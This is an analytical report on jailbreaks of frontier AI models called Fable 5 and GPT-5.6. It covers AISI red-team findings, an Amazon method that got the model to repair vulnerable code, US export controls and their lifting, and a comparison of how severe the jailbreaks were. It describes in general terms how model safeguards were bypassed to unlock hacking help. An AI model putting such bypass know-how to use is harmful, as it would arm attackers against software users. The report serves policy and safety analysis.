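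On launch day, Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, described the same results on X as "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). SiliconANGLE suggested that AISI's work might have led to the export controls, but Anthropic's later account attributes the controls to the Amazon report.

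Davies's description is barely compatible with Anthropic's claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. At launch, Anthropic acknowledged that AISI was making progress towards one. Its statement three days later named AISI among the testers and said none of them had found one, but didn't mention AISI's progress. Anyone who read only that statement would have thought the safeguards had held up better than they had.

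The claim also depends on what counts as "universal". Anthropic's system card uses the term for a jailbreak that unblocks most or all cyber tasks at once. AISI's jailbreak worked on more than one kind of offensive question, but AISI did not say how many. The jailbreak was also unreliable on long tasks.

An unnamed partner of Anthropic had tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on Fable 5, and none got the model to help with harmful single questions. AISI's specialists needed only hours to develop an attack that worked on such questions. The safeguards were evidently much better at stopping known jailbreaks than new ones.

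AISI's finding looks more serious than Amazon's because AISI's testers got answers to openly malicious requests, and sometimes malicious actions. AISI's finding was also public three days before the government acted. But Amazon's method was more worrying in one respect, because almost anyone could ask for a repair, while AISI's jailbreak took days of expert work.

AISI called its results interim and warned against comparing Fable 5 with other models by how long the results took to achieve. It had a short testing period and had to adapt its methods to long agentic tasks.

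On 30 June, Anthropic said that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. But Fable 5 had been offline since 12 June, so AISI may have had little opportunity to finish its attack.

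## How did a jailbreak lead to export controls, and why were they lifted?

The Commerce Department imposed the export controls one day after Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary about the Fable 5 jailbreak. Officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, but it had done neither when the order arrived. The department lifted the controls 18 days later, after Anthropic had trained a classifier to block Amazon's method and promised to cooperate more closely with the government. No official has published the standard the government applied, so outsiders can only infer it.

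### Earlier disputes

Anthropic and the Trump administration were already on bad terms. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which kept its models out of military work. Anthropic had refused a contract allowing the armed forces to use its models for any lawful purpose, because it wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The company challenged the label in court.

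Another dispute concerned foreign access to Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that officials approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and that Anthropic later told the officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. According to the Post, the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

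According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House says it first threatened Anthropic with export controls over such a case about two weeks before the jailbreak. A source close to Anthropic said the company cut off a global telecoms firm without any such threat. Either way, some officials had considered export controls before they heard from Amazon, so the jailbreak was probably not their only reason for acting.

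Officials still let the launch go ahead. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had told officials the planned date several times and they did not object. Anthropic says the government explicitly approved the release. An administration official later complained that the company had known a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway. But Anthropic had said publicly at launch that it expected people to find jailbreaks.

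### Amazon's warning

Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak soon after finding it, according to Herrera and Nolan. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because AI-powered cyberattacks could threaten the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent that day. Jassy also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models.

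In the account of two people familiar with Amazon, the warning was almost accidental. Politico's source said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). It is unclear whether the government had also asked for the tests.

Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had a financial reason not to exaggerate the problem. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning, but did not name them or say what they told officials. If they had evidence of their own, the government knew more than what was in Amazon's paper.

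### The calls on 12 June

The two sides disagree about what happened the next day. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Senior White House officials told Politico that the controls were a last resort. They also said that during one call, Bessent told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that he was making a bad decision. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, wrote on X that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused.

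A source at Anthropic told Axios that a caller at 1 pm gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat". The caller gave no further details. A source familiar with the company told Fortune that the government had not previously said it saw such a threat. In later calls, Amodei and his colleagues argued that the jailbreak was simple and did not reveal a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems.

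The sides even disagree about whether officials could reach Amodei. An official said the company had claimed he was at a wellness retreat, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source close to Anthropic denied there was a retreat and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 pm, almost three hours after the 90 minutes would have run out. By about 10 pm, Anthropic had taken both models offline.

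### Did Anthropic refuse to act?

In both versions, officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the model, and it had not done so when the letter arrived. Sources disagree on whether Anthropic refused to fix the jailbreak. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the company first responded that there was no real issue and that it would do nothing. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the matter.

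Anthropic's statement that evening partly supports the officials. The company said a narrow jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a model with hundreds of millions of users, so it evidently did not think the problem justified what officials were asking for.

But 90 minutes was probably too short for a real fix. Anthropic announced its new classifier 18 days later, and even a quicker version would have needed training and testing. If the deadline was as Anthropic's source described, the company could have met it only by withdrawing the models.

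Anthropic complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence. That is a fair criticism of the process, but Amazon had already told the company about the jailbreak, and by that evening Anthropic had reviewed the report it believed had prompted the order. It may still not have known which part of the report worried officials or what fix they would accept.

### What the order covered

The order was an "is informed" letter, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can use to tell a single company privately that it needs a licence for particular exports. Such letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. The government had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China, according to law professor Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says these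 letters usually concern dealings with specific parties and calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

Anthropic now needed a licence to send either model abroad or to make it available to any foreign person. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says that term excludes lawful permanent residents. Anthropic would therefore have needed a licence to give access to a French engineer in Paris or a French student on a visa in Boston, but not to a French citizen with a US green card. The requirement also applied to organisations incorporated outside the United States. Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties for violating it.

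In principle, Anthropic could have kept serving Americans, but checking nationality at login would not have been enough, because many people used its models through other companies' software. Greenberg Traurig noted that businesses might have to stop their foreign employees from using the models through internal tools. For example, if a Chicago insurer had built Fable 5 into its claims software, Anthropic would have seen the insurer's requests but not the nationality of the clerk who typed them. Switching off both models for everyone was the only quick way to be sure of complying.

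Rozenshtein warned that the ban on Anthropic's own foreign employees could lock out some of the researchers the company needed to fix the problem.

### Did the law allow it?

Lutnick cited two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces, let it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

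The main legal question is whether using a hosted model counts as an export. When someone abroad sends a prompt to Fable 5, the model runs on servers Anthropic controls, and the user receives only its answer. The weights, the numbers that make up the model, stay on those servers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote access to cloud software is not an export if the user receives no underlying technology or source code. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

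For access inside the United States, the government relied on the deemed-export rule, but Harvard Law Review doubts that answering a prompt "releases" the model's technology. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

The government could reply that a foreign company might copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking the model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese companies of doing this. But Harvard Law Review points out that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an expert can reconstruct source code from it with a lot of work. By analogy, the possibility of distillation is not enough to make ordinary use of a model an export.

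Rozenshtein gives the government a better argument. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which can include tools for cyberattacks, so a model's answer might count as controlled technology if it helped someone build such a tool. This would justify blocking dangerous answers, but blocking all foreign use would require showing that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably stop those answers. The jailbreak would then matter legally as evidence that the safeguards had failed. However, Harvard Law Review notes that Lutnick's letter targeted the models themselves and did not mention particular answers.

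The military-intelligence rule also fit poorly with an order that covered Canadians and Japanese as well as Chinese and Russians. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but the firm knows of no precedent for using that concern to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide.

In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless sets out the case for the order. Export controls have always covered software and intangible technology, and if a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous abilities, it is cautious to stop access first and resolve the technical arguments later. This is a sensible reason to act quickly, but it does not settle whether Congress gave the department power over remote use.

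Most of the legal commentary was sceptical. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Export-control experts made the same point about remote access in a Reuters story that the Miami Herald ran. The Commerce Department did not answer Reuters' questions about its authority.

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). It argued, among other things, that the government had exceeded its legal powers. The department lifted the controls a week later.

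### How the talks failed, then restarted

Over the weekend of 13 and 14 June, Amodei phoned officials to try to reverse the decision, and senior Anthropic technical staff travelled to Washington. Sacks wrote that the issue was serious but "should be easily resolved". Officials told Axios that the Commerce Department would meet Logan Graham, Dave Orr and Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic's technical staff on Monday 15 June.

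Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had ended by Tuesday with the controls still in place. They cite press accounts that officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass. No AI company could provide such safeguards.

On Thursday 18 June, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal to restore access and create a joint framework for judging how dangerous future jailbreaks were. This was a more realistic aim because it didn't depend on preventing every future jailbreak.

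On the same day, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House wrote to Lutnick. They asked what evidence the department had, whether other available models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

### The partial return of Mythos 5

On 26 June, Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter, which Axios quoted in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5, without a licence, to a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic described the organisations as US bodies that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained under the controls.

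Lutnick wrote that talks with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress". After the department evaluated the risk of the models falling into the wrong hands, he had also decided that appropriate safeguards were in place. Axios noted that it was unclear how Anthropic had dealt with the government's concerns. Lutnick reserved the right to change the approved list at any time and to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed.

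Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first. This makes sense if the government was mainly worried about who could use the models' hacking abilities. Officials could approve the organisations that used Mythos 5 one by one, but anyone could sign up for Fable 5, so preventing misuse depended much more on its safeguards.

A day later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that several agencies had judged Fable 5 safe to return but that the Pentagon and the NSA still had to agree. Imposing the controls had involved less consultation. According to S&P Global (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July that the original order had not gone through an interagency review and that the law did not require one for this kind of letter.

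### The new classifier

Anthropic worked with the government to train the new classifier. Anthropic says that in the few cases where Amazon's technique still gets through, the model may give some information but not enough detail to help an attacker.

The reported block rate of over 99% applies only to that technique. Anthropic did not say how many attempts it tested, or how well the classifier handled other ways of disguising the same request. The block rate is good evidence that Anthropic closed the gap Amazon reported, but little evidence of how hard it would be to find another.

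Anthropic is the only public source for CAISI's favourable verdict on the old and new safeguards. News coverage such as *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) also attributes the verdict and the block rate to the company. If Anthropic reported CAISI's view accurately, the government's experts did not think Fable 5's original safeguards were poor.

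### The terms for lifting the controls

On 30 June, Lutnick announced that Anthropic no longer needed an export licence for either model. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in return to find and deal with security risks, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to help write standards for later models. The Center for AI Safety described similar terms from a letter Lutnick sent to the company. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

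Anthropic published a more detailed list of commitments. When a new model significantly advances abilities that matter to national security, it will give officials early access to the model and its safeguards, and assign staff to help them run tests. It will tell the government about serious jailbreaks and let officials test the fixes. Anthropic also promised computing power for government research and help in developing a voluntary standard for the industry.

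Anthropic said the commitments combined existing work with new proposals. It had already worked with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years. The firmest changes were the promises to expand early access and to share information about jailbreaks quickly.

When Anthropic announced the end of the controls, it had restored access to Mythos 5 only for a set of US organisations. It was still coordinating with the government about its other partners, including those abroad, so the government kept some practical influence over who used the model after the licence requirement ended.

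### What rule did the government follow?

The events suggest that the government restricts a model when officials believe its hacking abilities are at least as strong as those of Mythos, a source they trust reports that the public can get around its safeguards, and the developer does not quickly fix the gap or withdraw the model. The government then lifts the restriction once the developer has blocked the reported method and promised further cooperation, and the relevant agencies have approved. This is an inference from a single case, and no official has stated the rule in this form.

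The condition about ability has the clearest support. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not exceed Mythos's level, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration. This would explain why the order did not cover Opus 4.8, even though Anthropic found that it could identify the same flaws that Fable 5 had identified in Amazon's tests.

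However, the model's abilities alone cannot explain the timing, because the government knew about the model before launch and did not stop it. Kessler told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He said the government makes its own assessments and pointed to CAISI as the office responsible. Yet officials acted three days after the launch and one day after Jassy's warning. Amazon's report, perhaps reinforced by the other companies' calls, is the most likely reason they changed their minds.

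The severity of the jailbreak does not seem to explain the order either. AISI's partial jailbreak looked more serious than Amazon's method, and Anthropic had published it on launch day, but no order followed. Officials may have overlooked AISI's result, or they may have taken Amazon's warning more seriously because it came from the head of a large company that was close to both sides.

A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and moved to fix the problem or pause access. The source had an interest in blaming Anthropic, but the account fits what Sacks wrote publicly.

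The reason the controls ended is less clear, because the new classifier, the agencies' approval and the commitments all came within a few days of each other. Nobody outside the talks can say which was essential. Officials may also have wanted time to strengthen the government's own national security systems. One told Axios on 12 June, for its first *Scoop* (2026) on the order, that the model had to stay locked down until this was done, perhaps within a few weeks.

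In July, Kessler suggested a different rule when he said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the June executive order. Officials had also told Axios that Anthropic failed to "honor" that order. But agencies were still designing the voluntary framework, so Anthropic had no finished procedure to follow.

Fear of Chinese access may also have contributed to the export controls. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak, though Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations. Without this suspicion, the same jailbreak might not have led to export controls.

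Some observers suspected that officials wanted to punish Anthropic. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to cut ties with the company. Sacks and the White House denied that the order was connected to that dispute, and the fairly quick settlement suggests that punishment was not the main aim. But distrust of Anthropic could still explain why officials gave it so little time.

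## Were the GPT-5.6 jailbreaks as severe as Fable 5's, as reporters said?

The GPT-5.6 jailbreaks were probably more severe than the one that led to export controls on Fable 5. They worked on a wide range of hacking requests, and some kept working through long agentic tasks. Amazon's researchers mainly got Fable 5 to repair code with flaws that weaker models could also find. Reporters drew the comparison from OpenAI's system card, and some credited it to AISI, which does not appear to have compared the jailbreaks publicly. The GPT-5.6 jailbreaks also look worse than AISI's own partial jailbreak of Fable 5, but that is much less certain because AISI tested the two models under different conditions.

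### What reporters wrote

*Jailbreaks to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 unlock dangerous cyber capabilities, U.K. agency finds* (Kahn, 2026) reported on 10 July, the day after Sol's public launch, that Sol "likely" had vulnerabilities similar to the one behind the export controls. The evidence was OpenAI's one-paragraph description of AISI's tests, from which Kahn judged that the GPT-5.6 jailbreaks "appear similar" to Amazon's. Both unlocked abilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities, that the developers had meant to keep from average users.

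That was a cautious inference, but Fortune presented it more strongly elsewhere on the page. One of the article's headlines, the one above the text, ends with "British agency says", as if AISI had made the comparison. The summary written for search engines and social media says the jailbreaks appear "at least as severe" as those that led to the controls on Fable 5.

Kahn also wrote that users who got past the safeguards could make the model "autonomously hack into systems", which goes further than the system card. OpenAI mentions long tasks in finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, which a tester can do entirely on their own computer. It does not say that a jailbroken GPT-5.6 broke into anything.

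The next day, the Russian technology site 3DNews reported that Sol had the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 and presented this as an announcement by AISI. In late July, Callahan (2026) went further in *Every Agent Built on GPT-5.6 Inherited the Ability to Find and Exploit*, writing for the technology site Forkast that AISI's findings suggested Sol's jailbreaks were "potentially more severe" than Fable 5's. The claim had begun three weeks earlier as a guess by two reporters that the weaknesses were similar.

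Callahan's version may be the most accurate of the three, but the article gives no reason to believe it. The article relies on OpenAI's system card and does not describe the Fable 5 jailbreak, except to call it "similar" one sentence earlier, so it does not independently confirm what Fortune reported.

Some of the confusion dates from June, when it was unclear which jailbreak had alarmed the US government. SiliconANGLE wrote that Anthropic had dismissed the flaw AISI found as a minor risk, but Anthropic was talking about the jailbreak that US officials had described to it, which came from Amazon. Readers of that coverage might have thought AISI had found the jailbreak behind the export controls and was now reporting the same thing in Sol.

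### Did AISI compare the two models?

AISI compared the models' hacking abilities, but there is no sign that it compared their jailbreaks. OpenAI's paragraph on AISI's findings does not mention Fable 5. AISI had warned against comparing its Fable 5 results with its tests of other models, and SC Media quoted the warning a month before Fortune's article.

The warning mainly rules out the argument that Sol's safeguards must be weaker because AISI's testers often broke them in hours but spent days on Fable 5. It is still reasonable to compare what the testers got each model to do, as long as the comparison accounts for differences between the tests.

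### What Fortune's experts said

Kahn quoted two security experts on AISI's findings. One was Margaret Cunningham, vice president of security and AI strategy at the cybersecurity company Darktrace. She also works with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, which restricted Fable 5. She said people should not treat the findings "as either catastrophic or irrelevant". She was less worried about one jailbroken model than about the general trend of flaws being found faster while defenders still need people to decide what matters, what they can patch and what they must contain.

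Stanislav Fort is the founder and chief technology officer of AISLE, an AI cybersecurity company, and previously worked at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He said OpenAI needed to patch what AISI had found, but that this would block only those attacks and "not the category as a whole". This agrees with AISI's expectation that more testing would turn up similar jailbreaks.

Both experts took AISI's findings seriously, but in these remarks neither compared them with the Fable 5 jailbreak. The remarks are evidence that the GPT-5.6 jailbreaks mattered, but not that they were as severe as Fable 5's.

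### How to compare severity

A jailbreak can be severe in one way and trivial in another. After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft scale, which it is developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale scores a jailbreak on four things:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond tools they already have
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn it into a real attack
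- how easily an attacker could get hold of it

Anthropic had an interest in how this scale turned out. A jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing new gets the lowest rating regardless of its other three scores, and Anthropic had already argued that Amazon's jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. But the four questions are sensible to ask about any jailbreak.

The table below covers them and adds the model's underlying ability, when the testers found the jailbreak, and how well the developer fixed it. It includes both Fable 5 jailbreaks. Reporters compared Amazon's with GPT-5.6, but AISI's is better evidence of the relative strength of the safeguards because AISI tested both models.

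| | GPT-5.6 (AISI) | Fable 5 (Amazon) | Fable 5 (AISI) | Which model looks worse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Universal within hacking | One way of asking for repairs | More than one kind of hacking question | GPT-5.6 |
| Depth | Long agentic tasks | Repairs, with manual work afterwards | Single answers, sometimes several steps | GPT-5.6 |
| Effort and access | Often hours, with inside information | A simple request | Hours for answers, about two more days for several steps | Fable 5 for Amazon's method; unclear for AISI's |
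| Output | No examples published | Known and planted flaws, one exploit | No examples published | Probably GPT-5.6 |
| What other models could do | Not tested | The same, according to Anthropic | Not tested | Probably GPT-5.6 |
| Underlying ability | Close to Mythos 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5 | Fable 5, slightly |
| Time of discovery | Before public launch | After public launch | Before public launch | Fable 5 for Amazon's method; unclear for AISI's |
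| Fix | Partial, with similar jailbreaks expected | Blocks the method over 99% of the time | None reported | GPT-5.6 against Amazon's method; unclear against AISI's |

### Breadth and depth

The biggest difference between the GPT-5.6 jailbreaks and Amazon's method is how much of an attack the model would carry out. Suppose a criminal has a copy of the clinic's booking software. With Amazon's method, he could ask Fable 5 to repair the code, then compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, but he would probably have to do much of the work of building an exploit himself. With one of AISI's jailbreaks, he might have been able to get GPT-5.6 to search the whole program for flaws and write exploits for them on its own.

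The companies' rules widen the gap in severity. OpenAI permits human-led searches for vulnerabilities, so a Sol user could have asked openly for most of what Amazon's researchers got by jailbreaking Fable 5. AISI's jailbreaks got GPT-5.6 to do things that even OpenAI's looser rules forbid. Fortune was right that both jailbreaks unlocked the ability to find vulnerabilities, but OpenAI was mainly trying to restrict long searches the model runs by itself.

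AISI's partial jailbreak of Fable 5 is a closer match. It got answers about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the same two areas OpenAI mentions. But AISI got GPT-5.6 to complete some of the long tasks, which it could not reliably do with Fable 5.

According to Anthropic, Trajectory Labs had some success with single answers in its search for a universal jailbreak of Anthropic's safeguards, but made only limited progress on agentic tasks. This is weaker evidence than AISI's result, because most outside testers attacked Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5. Still, both teams had more trouble with long tasks than with single questions, as Anthropic had intended.

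The GPT-5.6 jailbreaks look worse than Fable 5's in both breadth and depth. The main doubt is about their reliability, because OpenAI says that some "allowed for" completing long tasks but doesn't say how often the model succeeded.

### AISI's tests of both models

AISI's tests are the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because the same institute attacked both companies' cyber safeguards within a few months. But the tests differed in several ways that could have affected the results.

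AISI had extensive grey-box access to OpenAI's safeguards. Anthropic says it shared the final launch version of its safeguards for open-ended testing, but does not say how much of their inner workings AISI could see. If AISI saw less of Anthropic's safeguards than of OpenAI's, that could explain some of its slower progress against them.

AISI had only a short period to test Fable 5, but tested GPT-5.6 over several rounds of unknown length. With another week, AISI might have jailbroken Fable 5 on long tasks.

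AISI tested the version of Fable 5's safeguards that the public received, but it may not have tested the final version of GPT-5.6's. The GPT-5.6 result could therefore reflect weaker safeguards than those at launch.

If AISI did most of its work on GPT-5.6 after testing Fable 5, it could have reused the methods it had adapted for long agentic tasks, which would have put GPT-5.6 at a disadvantage. OpenAI gives no dates for the tests, so it is unclear whether this happened.

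AISI's first jailbreak of Fable 5 took only hours to develop, as did many of its GPT-5.6 jailbreaks. But OpenAI does not say whether the GPT-5.6 jailbreaks that worked on long tasks were among the quick ones, so AISI's speed is weak evidence of which model was easier to break.

AISI's success in every round against GPT-5.6 is more informative, because OpenAI was improving the safeguards between rounds. Anthropic's safeguards did not go through a comparable series of rounds before launch, and they might have failed too.

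AISI's tests suggest that Fable 5's safeguards were better at stopping long attacks. But nobody has published a comparison that gave the same testers the same access, tasks and number of days with the launch version of each model, and such a comparison could reverse the result.

Amazon's method needed far less effort than either of AISI's attacks, so Fable 5 looks worse on this point. But an attacker would still have needed some knowledge of hacking to turn Fable 5's answer into an attack. With a good universal jailbreak, they could have relied more on the model for that knowledge.

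Anthropic's draft scale would probably exaggerate this difference. It gives a jailbreak no points for being easy to obtain if a trusted tester keeps it confidential, as AISI did with the ones it reported to OpenAI, even though other people can look for similar jailbreaks.

### What the jailbreaks produced

In June, Fortune (2026) reported that a cybersecurity chief executive who had seen Amazon's research said it was not geared toward offensive purposes. Fortune's own earlier coverage therefore gave reason to doubt that the GPT-5.6 jailbreaks were much like Amazon's.

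AISI was trying to get forbidden help from both models. But no one has published an example of what GPT-5.6 or Fable 5 produced under its jailbreaks, so outsiders cannot judge how useful the output would have been to a criminal. AISI may have used only practice targets, and possibly none of the exploits was more dangerous than the one in Amazon's report.

AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 probably still look more severe, because they seemed to leave the model's offensive hacking skills intact on public tests. An attacker could have used those skills against a new target. There is no comparable evidence that Amazon's method gave access to Fable 5's full skills.

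### What other models could already do

A jailbreak adds little danger if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw from December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw before any other tool could would have been severe. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would give an attacker nothing new.

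By this standard, Amazon's method scores very low, because in Anthropic's tests, weaker models could find the same flaws and reproduce the exploit. No one has published evidence against that result.

Nobody has published a similar test for the GPT-5.6 jailbreaks. The best substitute is to compare Sol with what attackers already had, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware without a company monitoring them. In July, AISI reported that GLM-5.2 was better at hacking than any other open-weight model it had tested. It roughly matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on short tasks and Opus 4.5 on longer ones, which put it four to seven months behind the best closed models. A jailbroken Sol would therefore have given an attacker considerably more help than GLM-5.2, especially with long tasks.

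The other option was GPT-5.5, which was already public. AISI had found in the spring that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were both well ahead of the previous trend in hacking ability. GPT-5.5 also had a universal jailbreak. *The Fix Was In*, from the newsletter evidencetrail, quotes AISI's April finding that this jailbreak worked on "all malicious cyber queries OpenAI provided", including agentic ones. If OpenAI did not fully fix it, attackers may already have been able to get most of GPT-5.5's hacking help. The GPT-5.6 jailbreaks would then have added only the difference in hacking ability between GPT-5.5 and Sol.

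Testers disagree about how big that difference is. Irregular, a security company that tested Sol for OpenAI, found it equal to or slightly better than GPT-5.5. AISI found a larger improvement. Sol completed a simulated attack on a company network in seven of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5.

The GPT-5.6 jailbreaks probably look worse than Amazon's method here too, because Sol was at least slightly better than the alternatives. AISI's partial jailbreak of Fable 5 is harder to judge. Anthropic designed its own test tasks so that models like Opus 4.6 could usually complete them, so a jailbreak could succeed on those tasks without giving an attacker much that GLM-5.2 couldn't. AISI chose its own tests and has not said how difficult its requests were.

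### How capable were the underlying models?

If a jailbreak completely defeats a model's safeguards, the model is as dangerous as its underlying ability allows. Fable 5 would then be as capable as Mythos 5. Sol was close to Mythos 5 on most published tests but seems to have been weaker at writing exploits.

| Test | Sol | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, reported by OpenAI | 73.5% | – | 74.2% | – | – |
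| ExploitBench, reported by Anthropic | – | 78% | 69% | 34% | 40% |
| CyberGym, reported by each developer | 83.6% | 83.8% | 83.1% | – | 78.1% |
| The Last Ones, run by AISI | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 | – |

ExploitBench tests how close a model can get to a full exploit for 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives OpenAI's scores for Sol and Mythos Preview. Fortune (2026) had reported in June that Sol appeared slightly behind Mythos 5 on a key cybersecurity benchmark.

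The gap between Sol and Mythos 5 on ExploitBench may be larger than their scores of 73.5% and 78% suggest. OpenAI combined a model's results from five attempts at each flaw, while Anthropic combined three, and extra attempts can only raise the score. Both sets of results include Mythos Preview, which allows a rough comparison. Sol scored about one point below it in OpenAI's results, and Mythos 5 scored nine points above it in Anthropic's, which suggests a gap of around ten points. The companies also ran the test in slightly different ways, so this estimate is uncertain.

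CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in open-source software. Sol and Mythos 5 have almost the same score, but the test barely distinguishes between strong models. Opus 4.8 is only about six points behind Mythos 5 on CyberGym, even though it is far worse at writing exploits.

The Last Ones is AISI's simulation of a 32-step attack on a company network. The Decoder reported that AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it, and that Sol had the best result, ahead of Mythos 5. But Sol completed it only one more time than Mythos 5 in ten attempts, so the difference could easily be luck. The Mythos 5 results also came from early versions of the model.

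Neither model completed Doing Life, a similar simulation with some basic defences, such as antivirus software on every machine. Sol reached step 21 of 23 in three of its ten attempts. AISI reached nearly the same conclusion about both models, that they could attack small company networks with weak security once they were inside. The simulations had no human defenders, so real networks could be harder to attack.

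According to OpenAI, Sol failed to complete attacks on well-protected software mainly because it used poor judgement when developing exploits. It could research widely used programs for days at a time, but it had trouble choosing which leads to pursue and turning crashes into something an attacker could control.

Mythos 5 seems better at this kind of work, judging by its high success rate in Anthropic's Firefox test. But Anthropic ran the test without the browser's sandbox, which limits the damage an exploit can do, so the result does not show that Mythos 5 could complete the attacks that Sol could not. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in the lower of its two cyber risk tiers, which covers models that still need human help with large operations.

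Sol could still find new flaws in real products. Irregular tested it on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges based on current software and hardware. Sol solved 19 of 197, while GPT-5.5 solved 11 of 205. Sol found a flaw in a widely used database system that let users with read-only access change or delete data. GPT-5.5 had also found the most serious of the flaws Sol found.

Fable 5 therefore had slightly more dangerous abilities behind its safeguards, but that matters only if a jailbreak reaches them. AISI's jailbreaks appeared to give access to nearly all of GPT-5.6's ability, while no one has shown that Amazon's method reaches anything unique to Mythos 5. An attacker would probably have got more from a jailbroken Sol than from asking Fable 5 to repair code.

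### When the testers found the jailbreaks

Fable 5 looks worse than GPT-5.6 in terms of how many people could have exploited the jailbreaks. Amazon's researchers found their method after Fable 5 was public, and anyone could have used it until Anthropic shut the model down on 12 June. Kahn reported that AISI tested GPT-5.6 before its release, which gave OpenAI time to work on the jailbreaks. Only about 20 government-approved organisations had access during the limited preview, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

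The advantage is smaller than it seems, because AISI expected testers to find more jailbreaks like the ones it had reported. Fable 5 was public for only three days before the shutdown, but Sol stayed available after its launch, so attackers had much longer to look for a new jailbreak in it.

AISI also partially jailbroke Fable 5 before its launch, so both companies released a model knowing that AISI had got past its safeguards. OpenAI knew of more serious jailbreaks, but it had worked on fixing them. It is unclear which launch exposed the public to more risk.

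### How well the fixes worked

Anthropic has better evidence that it fixed Amazon's method than OpenAI has that it fixed AISI's jailbreaks. Anthropic published a block rate for its new classifier, but OpenAI didn't publish a success rate for its fixes.

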